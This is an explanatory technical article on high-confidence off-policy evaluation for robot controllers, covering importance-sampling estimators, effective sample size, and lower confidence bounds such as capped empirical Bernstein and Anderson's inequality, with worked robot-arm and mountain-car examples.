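# High-confidence off-policy evaluation for safe reinforcement learning in robotics

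## What it means to evaluate a robot policy from other policies' data

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for judging a decision rule before it is used. The methods use records of a system controlled by other decision rules to compute a lower bound on the new rule's average performance, and they give the probability that a bound computed this way is wrong. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to make sequences of decisions.

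Suppose a factory has a robot arm that picks parts out of a bin and sets them in a tray. The engineers have logged 2,000 episodes, one per part, recording the camera images, the joint commands and whether the part ended up in its slot, which it did 80 percent of the time. One of them has now trained a new controller and wants to know whether she can switch it on. A few hundred trial runs would tell her, but running them is risky. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, warn that a bad controller can hold up the line and, at worst, wreck the machine or injure someone working beside it. Trials are also expensive. According to *RoboFQE* (2026), a paper on judging camera-guided robot controllers from recorded data, the costs multiply with the number of candidates and development rounds, until evaluation becomes a bottleneck. Recordings accumulate anyway as people train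 robots, so the engineer would like to use the log to evaluate her controller.

### States, policies and returns

Such a task is usually modeled as a series of discrete steps. At each step the world is in some state, which for the arm includes the position and speed of every joint, the location of every part in the bin and anything else that affects what happens next. The controller receives an observation, such as a camera image and a force reading, and picks an action, such as a set of joint torques. The world then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. Here the reward is 1 at the step where the part drops into its slot and 0 at all others.

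A policy π is a rule for picking actions, and π(a|o) is the probability of choosing action a when the observation is o. An episode lasts at most T steps, where T is the horizon. A trajectory is the ordered record of one episode's observations, actions and rewards.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the possible states and actions, a distribution for the first state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Under the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy in an MDP observes the full state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. A robot with a camera is an example of a POMDP, since one part may be hidden under another.

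*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), the doctoral thesis that covers the subject most fully, uses the POMDP, although Thomas is mainly interested in MDPs. He notes that people often model real problems as MDPs when they don't fit, and that a guarantee proved for an MDP would not account for the resulting error. His policies are still memoryless, so the action depends only on the current observation. If the arm has to work out from earlier images where a hidden part lies, that inference must happen on the sensor side, before the policy gets its input.

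The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, possibly discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … (up to step T), with γ between 0 and 1.

A policy's performance, J(π), is its expected return, the average over infinitely many episodes. For the arm, with γ = 1, every return is 0 or 1, so J(π) is the success rate. In general, Thomas rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest possible return and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns.

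Rescaling returns to between 0 and 1 affects what a bound can show. One of Thomas's test problems is a four-by-four gridworld in which an agent walks for up to 100 steps and collects rewards between −10 and 10. A policy that moves at random has an average return of about −72.4, and a much better one has about −2.2. Thomas rescales with loose limits, −1,000 and 109, because tight ones may be unavailable in real applications. The two policies then score 0.836 and 0.900, so a lower bound on the better policy's score must be within about 0.06 of the true value to show any improvement over the random policy.

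### From an estimate to a guarantee

Plain off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates J(π) for an evaluation policy π using trajectories from behavior policies, the ones that controlled the system during recording. A bare estimate doesn't show how much data supports it. An estimate of 0.85 might rest on fifty episodes or fifty thousand, and an engineer would be right to treat the two very differently.

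The oldest technique, importance sampling, makes the problem worse because it weights each logged return by how much more likely the evaluation policy was than the logging policy to produce the recorded actions, and these weights vary enormously. Thomas applied it to 500,000 gridworld trajectories from the random policy. The average of the weighted returns matched the better policy's true performance, 0.900, to three decimal places. However, roughly 70 percent of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261, even though no policy can score above 1. This variation averages out over half a million trajectories, but a few dozen would most likely give an estimate that is far too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

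High-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE) therefore asks for a bound. Let D stand for n trajectories, each labeled with the behavior policy that produced it, and let δ be the error probability that the user will tolerate. The task is to compute from D a number B(D) such that

Pr( B(D) ≤ J(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, B(D) is a 95 percent confidence lower bound. An algorithm could meet this condition by always returning zero, since no rescaled return is negative. A valid bound can therefore be uninformative, and Thomas calls an HCOPE algorithm good when its bounds are tight, meaning as high as the condition allows. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) say the user should also be able to supply a performance level and get back the confidence that the new policy reaches it. The engineer with the arm would enter 0.80, the old controller's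 success rate.

The evaluation policy, the behavior policies and δ are fixed. J(π) is also fixed, but unknown. The trajectories are random, because running the old controller for another 2,000 episodes would have produced a different log. D is therefore random, and so is B(D).

The probability in the formula therefore describes how often the procedure produces a correct bound. If a hundred factories with identical arms each recorded their own 2,000 episodes and computed a 95 percent lower bound for the same new controller, on average at most five of the bounds would be above the true success rate. The engineer has only one log and cannot tell whether her bound is one of those that are too high.

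Thomas reports that people often misunderstood the meaning of a confidence bound when he presented the work. In his example, an executive asks a researcher for a 95 percent lower bound on a new policy's performance, and the researcher computes 0.8. The researcher can say that 0.8 is a 95 percent confidence lower bound, but not that performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. Once the data have been collected, the claim that J(π) is at least 0.8 is either true or false, with no randomness left. Assigning it a probability would require a prior distribution over J(π), which HCOPE does not use.

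The distinction has practical consequences. A team that evaluates 200 controllers in this way, each with a fresh log, could get as many as ten false bounds on average, and nothing in the output will show which ones are false. The guarantee also assumes that π was fixed before the data were used. It no longer applies if an engineer uses the same log to pick the most promising of many controllers and then to compute the bound.

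The bound also doesn't cover the next episode, because it concerns an average. If the success rate is exactly 0.8, the arm still drops one part in five, and any attempt may be a failure. Guarding against rare but severe harm requires bounds on other quantities.

### The standing assumptions

The guarantee rests on five assumptions about the log and the robot.

1. The user knows the behavior probabilities. For each recorded action she can compute b(a|o), the probability with which the behavior policy b chose it.
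2. The two policies overlap. Wherever π(a|o) is above zero, b(a|o) is above zero as well.
3. Returns lie between known limits, because each reward does and because every episode ends within T steps.
4. The trajectories are independent of one another.
5. The environment stays the same from episode to episode, in its starting conditions and dynamics as well as in its sensors and rewards.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) already noted in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that importance sampling needs a behavior policy that is known, Markov and explicitly given as action probabilities, and that complex agents may meet none of these conditions. For example, when a person steers a robot arm by remote control, there is no record of how likely she was to move the gripper two millimeters to the left.

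Precup and her co-authors also required more overlap than the list does, since their behavior policy had to give every action some chance in every state. The weaker condition is enough. If it fails because the new controller uses a motion that the old one never tried, the log has no information about the result. Thomas proves that if returns are never negative, the expected weighted return still cannot exceed the true performance, so a lower bound remains valid but becomes looser. An upper bound from the same weighted returns may not be valid.

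The data points must be independent, and the steps within an episode depend on each other, so each episode counts as one data point. If each of the arm's 2,000 episodes has 500 steps, the log holds a million transitions, but n is 2,000.

Thomas assumes that the environment does not change, and he uses a robot as an example of how this assumption can fail. If the robot has worn since the data were recorded, its dynamics may have changed, and his analysis will not account for that. He thinks some assumption of this kind is necessary, because any method that predicts future behavior from past data has to assume that the two resemble each other.

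The engineer can satisfy some of the five assumptions by design. She can have the old controller add a little randomness to its commands and store the probabilities, and she can define the reward so that its limits are known. But design can't guarantee that the gearbox still behaves as it did last spring, so she has to vouch for that herself. In practice, most of the assumptions are hard to meet with robot data.

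### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

HCOPE is usually one component of a larger procedure, which searches for a better policy and proposes it only if the bound is high enough. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh give such procedures a strict definition of safety. The user names a performance floor and a δ. An algorithm is safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the floor is at most δ. The only assumption it may make is that the environment is a POMDP, and the promise has to hold however anyone tunes the algorithm's settings. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, of a Stanford course, uses the old policy's performance as the natural floor:

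Pr( J(A(D)) ≥ J(b) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where A(D) is the policy that algorithm A produces from the data. Here the policy is random too, since a different log would have led the algorithm to a different proposal.

A semi-safe algorithm would be safe if one further assumption, which is reasonable but false, were true. The standard example is the assumption that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which is nearly right for a large sample but may be badly wrong for a small one. Thomas makes the same distinction between exact and approximate HCOPE methods. Given the standing assumptions, an exact method keeps the error rate at or below δ for any number of trajectories, whereas an approximate method's error rate is only near δ and may be higher.

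Researchers settle for the second kind because it needs less data. Hanna and colleagues judge that exact bounds need too many trajectories to be practical in "data-scarce settings such as robotics". They instead use bootstrapping, which resamples the recorded data many times to see how much an estimate fluctuates. Earlier work had found that it needs about a tenth as much data. They classify their intervals as semi-safe, and add that medical researchers rely on the bootstrap for high-risk predictions. That precedent is only somewhat reassuring, because importance-weighted returns have much longer tails than most medical measurements.

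Thomas and colleagues also argue that semi-safe algorithms are most attractive where the POMDP assumption is less accurate than the normal approximation. If the robot is wearing out, a slight departure from the normal distribution may be a minor problem by comparison. This is a fair point, but the two errors need not cancel. A worn joint and a small sample can both push the bound above the true value, which compounds the approximate method's error. The argument does show that an exact bound is exact only relative to its assumptions.

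"Safe" needs similar care. In this literature, calling a policy safe describes what the data justify believing about it, not the policy itself, as Thomas and colleagues say explicitly. The term also covers only what the reward measures. The arm in the example earns its 1 whenever the part lands in the slot, so a controller that hits the fixture on every pass but still places the part would easily score above the floor.

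### Where the method came from

The core statistical method is older than its use for safety. Precup and colleagues used importance sampling, already a classical technique, to evaluate one policy with another's data. A robot or program can follow only one policy at a time, and for efficiency they wanted it to learn about many from the same stream of experience. They proved that their basic estimators converge to the correct value as the data grow, and compared them on 100 randomly generated MDPs. But convergence in the limit does not bound the error of an estimate made from a fixed number of episodes, such as 2,000.

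Thomas knew of two earlier attempts at practical confidence bounds. In 2007, Mannor and colleagues used an estimated finite-state model of the environment. In 2013, Bottou and colleagues independently developed a method similar to his, but approximate. In two 2015 papers with Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, and in his thesis that September, Thomas named the problem and presented the first exact methods he considered practical.

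Thomas and colleagues used advertising as their main demonstration. Working with Adobe, they trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of up to 20 steps, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement based on 31 numbers describing the user, and a click earned a reward of 1. The task was hard because only about 0.38 percent of steps earned a reward under random choice. But it suited the assumptions well, because software that picks at random between two options can store the probability of each pick, and visitors arrive in large numbers, mostly independently of one another. A robot arm that sends continuous torques to its joints for several hundred steps has none of these advantages, and each additional step multiplies another probability ratio into the weight on its return.

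## Reweighting logged trajectories by importance sampling

The old controller (the behavior policy b) produces some episodes more often, and others less often, than the new controller (the evaluation policy π) would. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting the logged episodes, so that an episode twice as likely under π as under b counts double.

### Why the dynamics cancel

The probability of an episode depends on how the parts lie in the bin and how they slip in the gripper, and nobody has an exact model of either. Fortunately the correction doesn't need one. When the policy sees the full state, the probability of a trajectory h is a product:

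P_π(h) = d(s₁) π(a₁|s₁) p(s₂, r₁|s₁, a₁) π(a₂|s₂) p(s₃, r₂|s₂, a₂) …

Here d is the distribution of starting states, and p is the probability of the next state and reward. The product under b has the same d and p but different action probabilities, so d and p, which are unknown, cancel in the ratio of the two products.

A robot with a camera logs observations instead of states, so the probability of its record is a sum over all the hidden state sequences that could have produced it. But the policy acts on the observation alone. Its action probabilities are therefore the same in every term of the sum and can be moved outside it, and what remains is identical for both policies. The ratio, called the importance weight, is

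w = [π(a₁|o₁) / b(a₁|o₁)] × [π(a₂|o₂) / b(a₂|o₂)] × … × [π(a_T|o_T) / b(a_T|o_T)],

with probability densities in place of probabilities when the actions are continuous. The product wG is the importance-weighted return.

Its expected value under the behavior policy is the evaluation policy's performance:

E_b[wG] = Σ_h P_b(h) × [P_π(h) / P_b(h)] × G(h) = Σ_h P_π(h) G(h) = J(π).

The sum runs over the trajectories that b can produce, so the last equality needs the overlap assumption that π can produce no others. Under this assumption, the estimator is unbiased, even with a single trajectory. If several controllers produced the log, the denominator of each trajectory's weight uses the probabilities of the controller that produced it. Setting G to 1 in the same proof shows that the expected weight is 1.

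### Four ways to combine the weights

Ordinary importance sampling takes the plain average over the log:

IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ.

It multiplies every reward by the ratios for the whole episode, including those for actions taken after the reward arrived. Later actions can't change an earlier reward, so their ratios add only noise. Precup and colleagues removed them. Write wᵢ(t) for the product of the ratios in episode i up to step t, and rᵢ(t) for the reward at that step. The per-decision estimate is

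PDIS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ wᵢ(t) rᵢ(t).

The per-decision estimate is still unbiased, because the ratios after each reward have an expected product of 1 whatever happened before them. How much it helps depends on when the rewards arrive. If the arm's episode ends as the part drops into its slot, there are no later ratios to remove, and the per-decision and ordinary estimates are identical. If the recording continues while the arm returns to its rest position, the per-decision estimate omits the ratios from that motion. In the gridworld described earlier, a per-decision estimate had about one-fifteenth the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling for one pair of policies that collected rewards evenly over 100 steps, but 72 percent of it for another pair that collected most of their reward at the end.

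Another comparison from that gridworld is easy to misread. On the 500,000 trajectories whose largest ordinary weighted return was 68, the per-decision values stayed between about 0.8 and 1.6. Most of this improvement comes from the rescaling. The rescaled return includes a constant of about 0.9, because the lowest possible return was set at −1,000, and ordinary importance sampling multiplies this constant by the weight as well. The per-decision formula weights only the raw rewards and adds the constant afterward. But raw rewards can be negative, so its values have a theoretical minimum of about −10⁵⁸, which makes it nearly useless for a lower bound. Subtracting the smallest possible reward at every step, and adding the total back at the end, restores a minimum of zero. The largest observed value then rises again to about 60. (Doubly robust estimators make better use of the same effect by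 subtracting a learned prediction.)

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of by n:

WIS = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The weighted importance sampling estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always stays within their range. Even an enormous weight can't push an estimated success rate above 1, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator. However, the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, whose expected value is J(b), the old controller's performance. As the log grows, the average weight approaches 1 and the formula approaches ordinary importance sampling. The estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to the correct value, J(π).

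The per-decision weighted estimate does the same at each step:

PDWIS = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ [ Σᵢ wᵢ(t) rᵢ(t) / Σᵢ wᵢ(t) ].

Episodes that end early stay in the sums, with zero reward and their last weight at each remaining step. This estimate is biased but consistent, and it helps most when rewards are spread over the episode. Normalizing at each step is essential for consistency. Precup and colleagues instead divided the whole numerator by one sum over all episodes and steps, and wrongly called the result consistent. For example, if the two policies are identical and γ is 1, every weight is 1, and their formula gives the average reward per step instead of per episode.

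That probably explains a result that surprised them. In their random test problems, each state offered two actions, and the evaluation policy took the first one 80 percent of the time. The data came either from a policy that chose evenly or from one that took the first action 20 percent of the time. Over up to 1,000 episodes, ordinary importance sampling was slow and noisy, and weighted importance sampling did much better. But their weighted per-decision version did fairly poorly on both kinds of data.

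Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a biased estimate can be better. Mean squared error is variance plus squared bias, so a little bias is worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance. They find the same drift from J(b) to J(π) in their own weighted estimator and consider it predictable and sometimes desirable. The drift is less desirable for safety, because if the new controller is worse than the old one, the estimate starts too high, at the old one's performance, and may stay there on a small log.

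The weighted estimate may stay near the behavior policy's score even when the log is large. In one gridworld test, the behavior policy scored about 0.90 and the evaluation policy about 0.97. Half of the evaluation policy's episodes followed a single sequence of moves, which the behavior policy would produce with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. After four million logged trajectories, the weighted estimate had moved little from 0.90 toward 0.97.

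### A seven-joint arm

The gridworld policies differed greatly, but small differences also accumulate. Suppose the old controller draws the command for each of the arm's seven joints from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the observation and whose standard deviation σ is one degree. The new controller has the same σ, but its means are 0.1σ higher on every joint at every step.

If a recorded command lies z standard deviations above the old mean, the ratio for that joint is exp(0.1z − 0.005). Over T steps, the logarithm of the weight is the sum of 7T such exponents. Each z is an independent standard normal draw, whatever the arm is doing, so log w is normal with mean −0.035T and variance 0.07T. By the standard formula for the exponential of a normal variable, the weight has expected value 1, as it must, and

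E_b[w²] = exp(0.07T).

This number determines how useful the log is. The effective sample size is the number of episodes from the new controller that would be about as informative as the weighted log. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition, n / E_b[w²]. For the engineer's 2,000 episodes, it works out as follows.

| Steps T | Median weight in the log | Expected squared weight | Effective sample size of 2,000 episodes |
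|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 4.1 | 493 |
| 100 | 0.030 | about 1,100 | 1.8 |
| 520 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 6 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

At 20 commands per second, 100 steps take five seconds and 520 take 26 seconds. So 2,000 recordings of a five-second task are equivalent to about two trials.

Importance sampling goes wrong here because a few trajectories have very large weights. At T = 100, about 91 percent of logged trajectories have a weight below 1, even though the average weight is 1. Half of the episodes that the new controller would produce have a weight above exp(3.5), or about 33. These episodes account for half of the total expected weight, but the old controller produces them only about 0.4 percent of the time. A log of 100 episodes therefore has about a two-thirds chance of containing none of them.

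Suppose both controllers succeed 80 percent of the time and success is unrelated to the weight. If the log contains no weight above 33, the ordinary estimate averages 0.40, half the true value. The sample variance of the weights in such a log averages about 4, while the true variance is about 1,100, because the missing high-weight trajectories cause most of the variation. An engineer using the usual standard error would report roughly 0.40 ± 0.19, although the estimate's true standard deviation is about 3.

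Because the estimator is unbiased, high estimates from a few logs must offset these low values. About one log in eighty contains a trajectory with a weight above 500, and if that trajectory was a success, it alone adds more than 5 to the estimated success rate. But most logs give an estimate that is too low and looks more precise than it is.

Estimating the effective sample size from the log can mislead in the same way. Since E_b[w²] is usually unknown, people use the estimate (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ², which can't fall below 1. For 100 episodes of 100 steps, the definition gives 0.09, so the estimate is at least ten times too high. An estimate near 1 is a clear warning, but a moderately large one may only mean that the high-weight trajectories have not yet appeared in the log.

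Sixty-four real trials of the new controller would measure an 80 percent success rate with a standard error of 0.05. Under the same assumptions, weighted importance sampling would need about 70,000 logged episodes for that precision (64 times 1,097, by a large-sample approximation), and ordinary importance sampling would need about 350,000.

### Growth with the horizon, and infinite variance

Metelli and colleagues express the problem through the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its exponentiated form of order 2 is the expected squared weight:

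d₂(π‖b) = E_b[w²].

The variance of the weights is d₂ − 1. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at most d₂/n. The divergence is the logarithm of d₂. In the example, each joint adds 0.01 to the divergence at each step, for a total of 0.07T. Because the divergence grows in proportion to the length of the task, the variance of the weights grows exponentially.

Each joint contributes to the exponent the squared distance between the two means, measured in units of σ. With a gap of 0.01σ instead of 0.1σ, the expected squared weight would be only 1.07 at 100 steps and 1.44 at 520, so importance sampling works well for very small changes to a policy. It works less well for more precise robots if the means stay the same distance apart. If both controllers use half as much noise and their means remain a tenth of a degree apart, the gap becomes 0.2σ, the exponent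 quadruples, and the expected squared weight at 100 steps rises to about 10¹².

Differences in the amount of noise matter even more. For one joint at one step, with means a distance Δ apart and standard deviations σ_π and σ_b, the Gaussian formula gives

d₂ = σ_b² / (σ_π √(2σ_b² − σ_π²)) × exp( Δ² / (2σ_b² − σ_π²) ).

A new controller with the same means but 20 percent more noise has d₂ = 1.11 per joint per step. Over seven joints and 100 steps, this multiplies to about 5 × 10³².

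The formula also shows where the variance becomes infinite. To compute d₂ one integrates π²/b over all actions. The numerator falls off as exp(−a²/σ_π²), and dividing by b multiplies it by exp(a²/2σ_b²). The integral is finite only if the first effect is stronger, which requires σ_π² < 2σ_b². Once the evaluation policy's action variance is at least twice the behavior policy's, one joint at one step is enough to make the variance of the weights infinite. In terms of standard deviation the limit is a factor of about 1.41. (The main text of Metelli and colleagues gives the condition as σ_π < 2σ_b, but the formula in their appendix requires the stricter one.)

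The ordinary estimate is still unbiased and converges when its variance is infinite, but its effective sample size is zero for any n. The infinite variance may be undetectable from the log, since any finite set of weights has a finite sample variance. The weighted estimate always has finite variance because it stays within the range of the returns, but it can still be inaccurate.

Policies with a few discrete actions avoid infinite weights, but the distribution of weighted returns can still have a very long tail. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 trajectories of a simplified mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley within 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316. The largest possible value was about 10⁹·⁴, because the worst action ratio, about 3, could occur at every step and the ratios are multiplied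 together.

Randomizing once per episode avoids the long product. Metelli and colleagues also study controllers that draw their parameters at the start of an episode and then act deterministically. The weight is then a single ratio, the probability of those parameters under the new distribution divided by their probability under the old one. Its expected square grows with the number of parameters instead of the horizon. With a shift of 0.1σ in each parameter, the expected squared weight is about 2 for a controller with 70 parameters and about 22,000 for one with 1,000. The method suits small controllers whose logging the engineer can plan in advance, and it evaluates a distribution over controllers instead of a single one. State-distribution ratios are another way to avoid the product.

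### Actions the log never contains

The Gaussian controllers satisfy the overlap assumption because each gives every command some probability, but the log may still be nearly useless for off-policy evaluation. If overlap fails, the computation runs without an error message, because an action with zero probability under b never appears in b's log and so can't cause a division by zero.

Thomas and colleagues prove what happens to the expected value. The sum in the unbiasedness proof runs only over trajectories that b can produce, so

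E_b[wG] = J(π) − Σ P_π(h) G(h), summed over the trajectories that π can produce and b cannot.

When returns are never negative, leaving out trajectories that the logging policy cannot produce can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound stays valid without full overlap. If the arm scored 0 for success and −1 for failure, leaving out failures would raise the estimate. A lower bound therefore needs returns shifted so that their minimum is zero, and a per-decision estimate needs each reward shifted in the same way.

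Suppose the new controller sets the part down and grips it again in 30 percent of its episodes, which the old controller never did, and succeeds in 90 percent of the others. The ordinary importance sampling estimate then has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the episodes with a second grip all fail, the true success rate is also 0.63. If 90 percent of them succeed, the true rate is 0.90 and the estimate is much too low. The log can't be used to determine which case holds, because it contains no episodes with a second grip. Of the two rates, only 0.63 doesn't overstate performance in either case.

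Weighted importance sampling loses this protection. The expected weight is now 0.7 instead of 1, and dividing by it raises the estimate back to 0.90, no matter how many episodes the log contains. If the second grip always drops the part, the engineer would expect a 90 percent success rate from a controller that fails more than a third of the time.

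## Turning weighted returns into a lower confidence bound

With full overlap, the weighted return X = wG has expected value J(π), so bounding J(π) becomes the old statistical problem of computing, from n independent draws of a random variable, a number that lies below the variable's mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The textbook solutions assume that the variable has a known maximum b. For a weighted return, b can be enormous even when almost every recorded value is below 1, so most of the effort goes into keeping b from affecting the bound.

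### How the largest possible return enters the bound

Write X̄ for the average weighted return in the log. By Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin is proportional to b, so offsetting a b ten times as large takes a hundred times as much data. This is because, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, Hoeffding's interval always allows for the worst possible variance, which is 1/4 for a variable between 0 and 1. For a variable between 0 and b, it is b²/4, which occurs when the variable equals 0 half the time and b the other half. No weighted return can have this distribution if b is large, because its mean, J(π), would be b/2, and J(π) can't exceed 1.

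Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality of 2009 uses the sample variance V instead:

J(π) ≥ X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here b appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes the same distinction for importance sampling bounds in general. Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the largest possible weight, while Bernstein-type bounds depend mainly on the expected squared weight, the d₂ discussed earlier.

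For one-step decisions, b is easy to find. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) applies the empirical Bernstein bound to search rankings and computes b as the largest reward divided by the smallest logging probability. But b can be much larger than most of the weights. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most of the weights are then only 5, while b is 1,000. Over a horizon of T steps the problem is far worse, because b is the largest one-step ratio raised to the power T.

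Anderson's inequality of 1969 avoids b altogether. The mean of a nonnegative variable equals the area under the curve that gives, for each level, the probability of exceeding it. The log supplies an estimate of this curve, and a theorem by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz limits how far the estimate can be from the truth at any level. With ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), the true curve is nowhere lower than the estimate minus ε, except with probability at most δ. Anderson therefore lowers the whole curve by ε, cuts it off at zero and takes the area that remains. If z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ are the sorted weighted returns and z₀ = 0, the result is

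J(π) ≥ Σᵢ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) × max(0, 1 − i/n − ε), summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

This amounts to counting the largest weighted returns, a fraction ε of the log, as zero. Thomas and colleagues describe Anderson's bound as depending on the largest observed value, but that value cancels out in the formula they print. The method is limited to identically distributed returns, so all the trajectories must come from a single behavior policy.

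### Capping the weighted returns

The exact method of Thomas and colleagues, their Theorem 1, changes the data before applying the empirical Bernstein inequality. It replaces each weighted return X by Y = min(X, c), where c is a cap that the user chooses. The capped returns lie between 0 and c, so the inequality applies with c in place of b. Capping can only lower a mean, so E[Y] ≤ E[X] ≤ J(π), and any number below E[Y] is also below J(π). With Ȳ and V_Y for the average and sample variance of the capped returns, the bound is

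J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The proof uses only E[X] ≤ J(π), so the bound stays valid when the old controller never tried some of the new one's actions. The bound also covers controllers that draw their commands from normal distributions, whose weights often have no upper limit. The Hoeffding and uncapped Bernstein bounds require a finite limit, so they don't apply in those cases. The full theorem allows a different cap for each trajectory, which can help when several controllers produced the log, but Thomas and colleagues use a single c in practice.

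A high cap inflates the last term, as a large b would, while a low cap removes return that the new controller would earn. The best cap lies in between, and the user must choose it without looking at the data used to compute the bound. If someone tried fifty caps on the same log and reported the highest bound, the error probability could exceed δ, because the highest of fifty bounds is more likely to be too high by chance than a bound from a single cap chosen in advance.

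Thomas and colleagues therefore use one-twentieth of the logged trajectories to choose the cap c and the rest to compute the bound. For each candidate cap, they use the mean and variance of the capped returns in the smaller part to predict the bound on the larger part. They choose the cap with the highest predicted bound, but never one below 1. They call the scheme ad hoc, and it can choose poorly when the log is small. With 2,000 episodes, the smaller part has only 100, which may include none of the rare large weights. The chosen cap may then be far from the best one, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

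### The mountain-car comparison

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on the mountain-car log described earlier, whose 100,000 weighted returns average 0.191. The middle column, calculated from the formulas, gives the size of the term that depends on the range.

| Method | Term that depends on the range | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein (Theorem 1) | 0.00009 × c | 0.154 |
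| Anderson | none | 0.055 |
| Maurer–Pontil empirical Bernstein | 0.000086 × b | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | 0.00387 × b | −5,831,000 |

Performance can't be negative, so the last two bounds carry no information about it, but we can use them to recover b. Dividing 5,831,000 by 0.00387 and 129,703 by 0.000086 gives about 1.5 × 10⁹ in both cases. The paper prints b as 10⁹·⁴, or about 2.5 × 10⁹, which would have produced bounds of about −9.7 million and −216,000. The printed exponent is probably a mistake, and the ranking is the same either way. With b at 1.5 × 10⁹, shrinking Hoeffding's margin to 0.05 would take about 10²¹ trajectories, and shrinking the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound to 0.05 would take about 260 billion.

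Anderson's bound shows that a few trajectories in the log supply most of the total weighted return. For n = 100,000, ε is 0.0043, so the method counts the 429 largest weighted returns as zero. This lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055. Those 429 returns, from fewer than one trajectory in two hundred, must therefore have averaged about 32 each and supplied 71 percent of the total.

Capping keeps most of that contribution. On this log the best cap was about 100, so a weighted return of 32 counts in full and the largest, about 316, counts as 100. The capped bound is 0.037 below the sample mean. About 0.009 of that gap comes from the range term, and the rest comes from the variance term and the return lost to capping.

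The bounds ranked the same way in the advertising test, but showing an improvement was much harder. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, so the bound had to come within about 0.01 of the new policy's true score to show any improvement. With two million trajectories, the capped bound was 0.077, just above the old policy's score. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

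Thomas and colleagues thought an improvement to 0.077, their first lower bound, might be too small to justify the cost of deployment. They collected three million more trajectories and got a bound of 0.0803 from all five million. They then deployed the new policy for another million trajectories and computed a third bound, printed in the paper as 0.81, though it must be 0.081. Each bound alone has an error probability of at most 5 percent. But if a team keeps collecting data until the bound looks good enough, the probability that at least one of three bounds is too high may be as large as 15 percent.

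The engineer with the robot arm can also use the formula to find the confidence that the new controller reaches 0.80, the old controller's success rate. She sets the bound equal to 0.80 and solves for δ. With q = ln(2/δ), this is a quadratic equation in √q, and the confidence is 1 − 2e^(−q). If the equation has no positive solution, or if 2e^(−q) is above 1, the confidence is zero. As with the cap, she should choose 0.80 before seeing the result.

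### Why capping gives no useful upper bound

Capping can be used for a lower bound on J(π), but not for an upper bound. An upper bound on the capped mean may be below J(π), because capping removes the part of each weighted return above the cap c, and that part might be large. The log limits how often a weighted return exceeds c, but not by how much. In the mountain-car log, no weighted return exceeded about 316. With 100,000 trajectories, this implies with 95 percent confidence that larger values have a probability of at most 0.00003. But a single weighted return could be as large as 1.5 × 10⁹, so these rare values could raise the mean by as much as 45,000.

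A useful upper bound requires weighting 1 − G instead of G. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so 1 − G is how far an episode fell short of the maximum return, and with full overlap w(1 − G) has expected value 1 − J(π). If L is a capped lower bound on this expected value, then 1 − L is an upper bound on J(π). Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the mirroring trick and credit it to Thomas and his co-authors. It also works without full overlap, because leaving out trajectories can only lower the expected value of w(1 − G). For the arm, the upper bound depends on the weighted failures in the log and the lower bound on the weighted successes.

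### A bound for normalized weights

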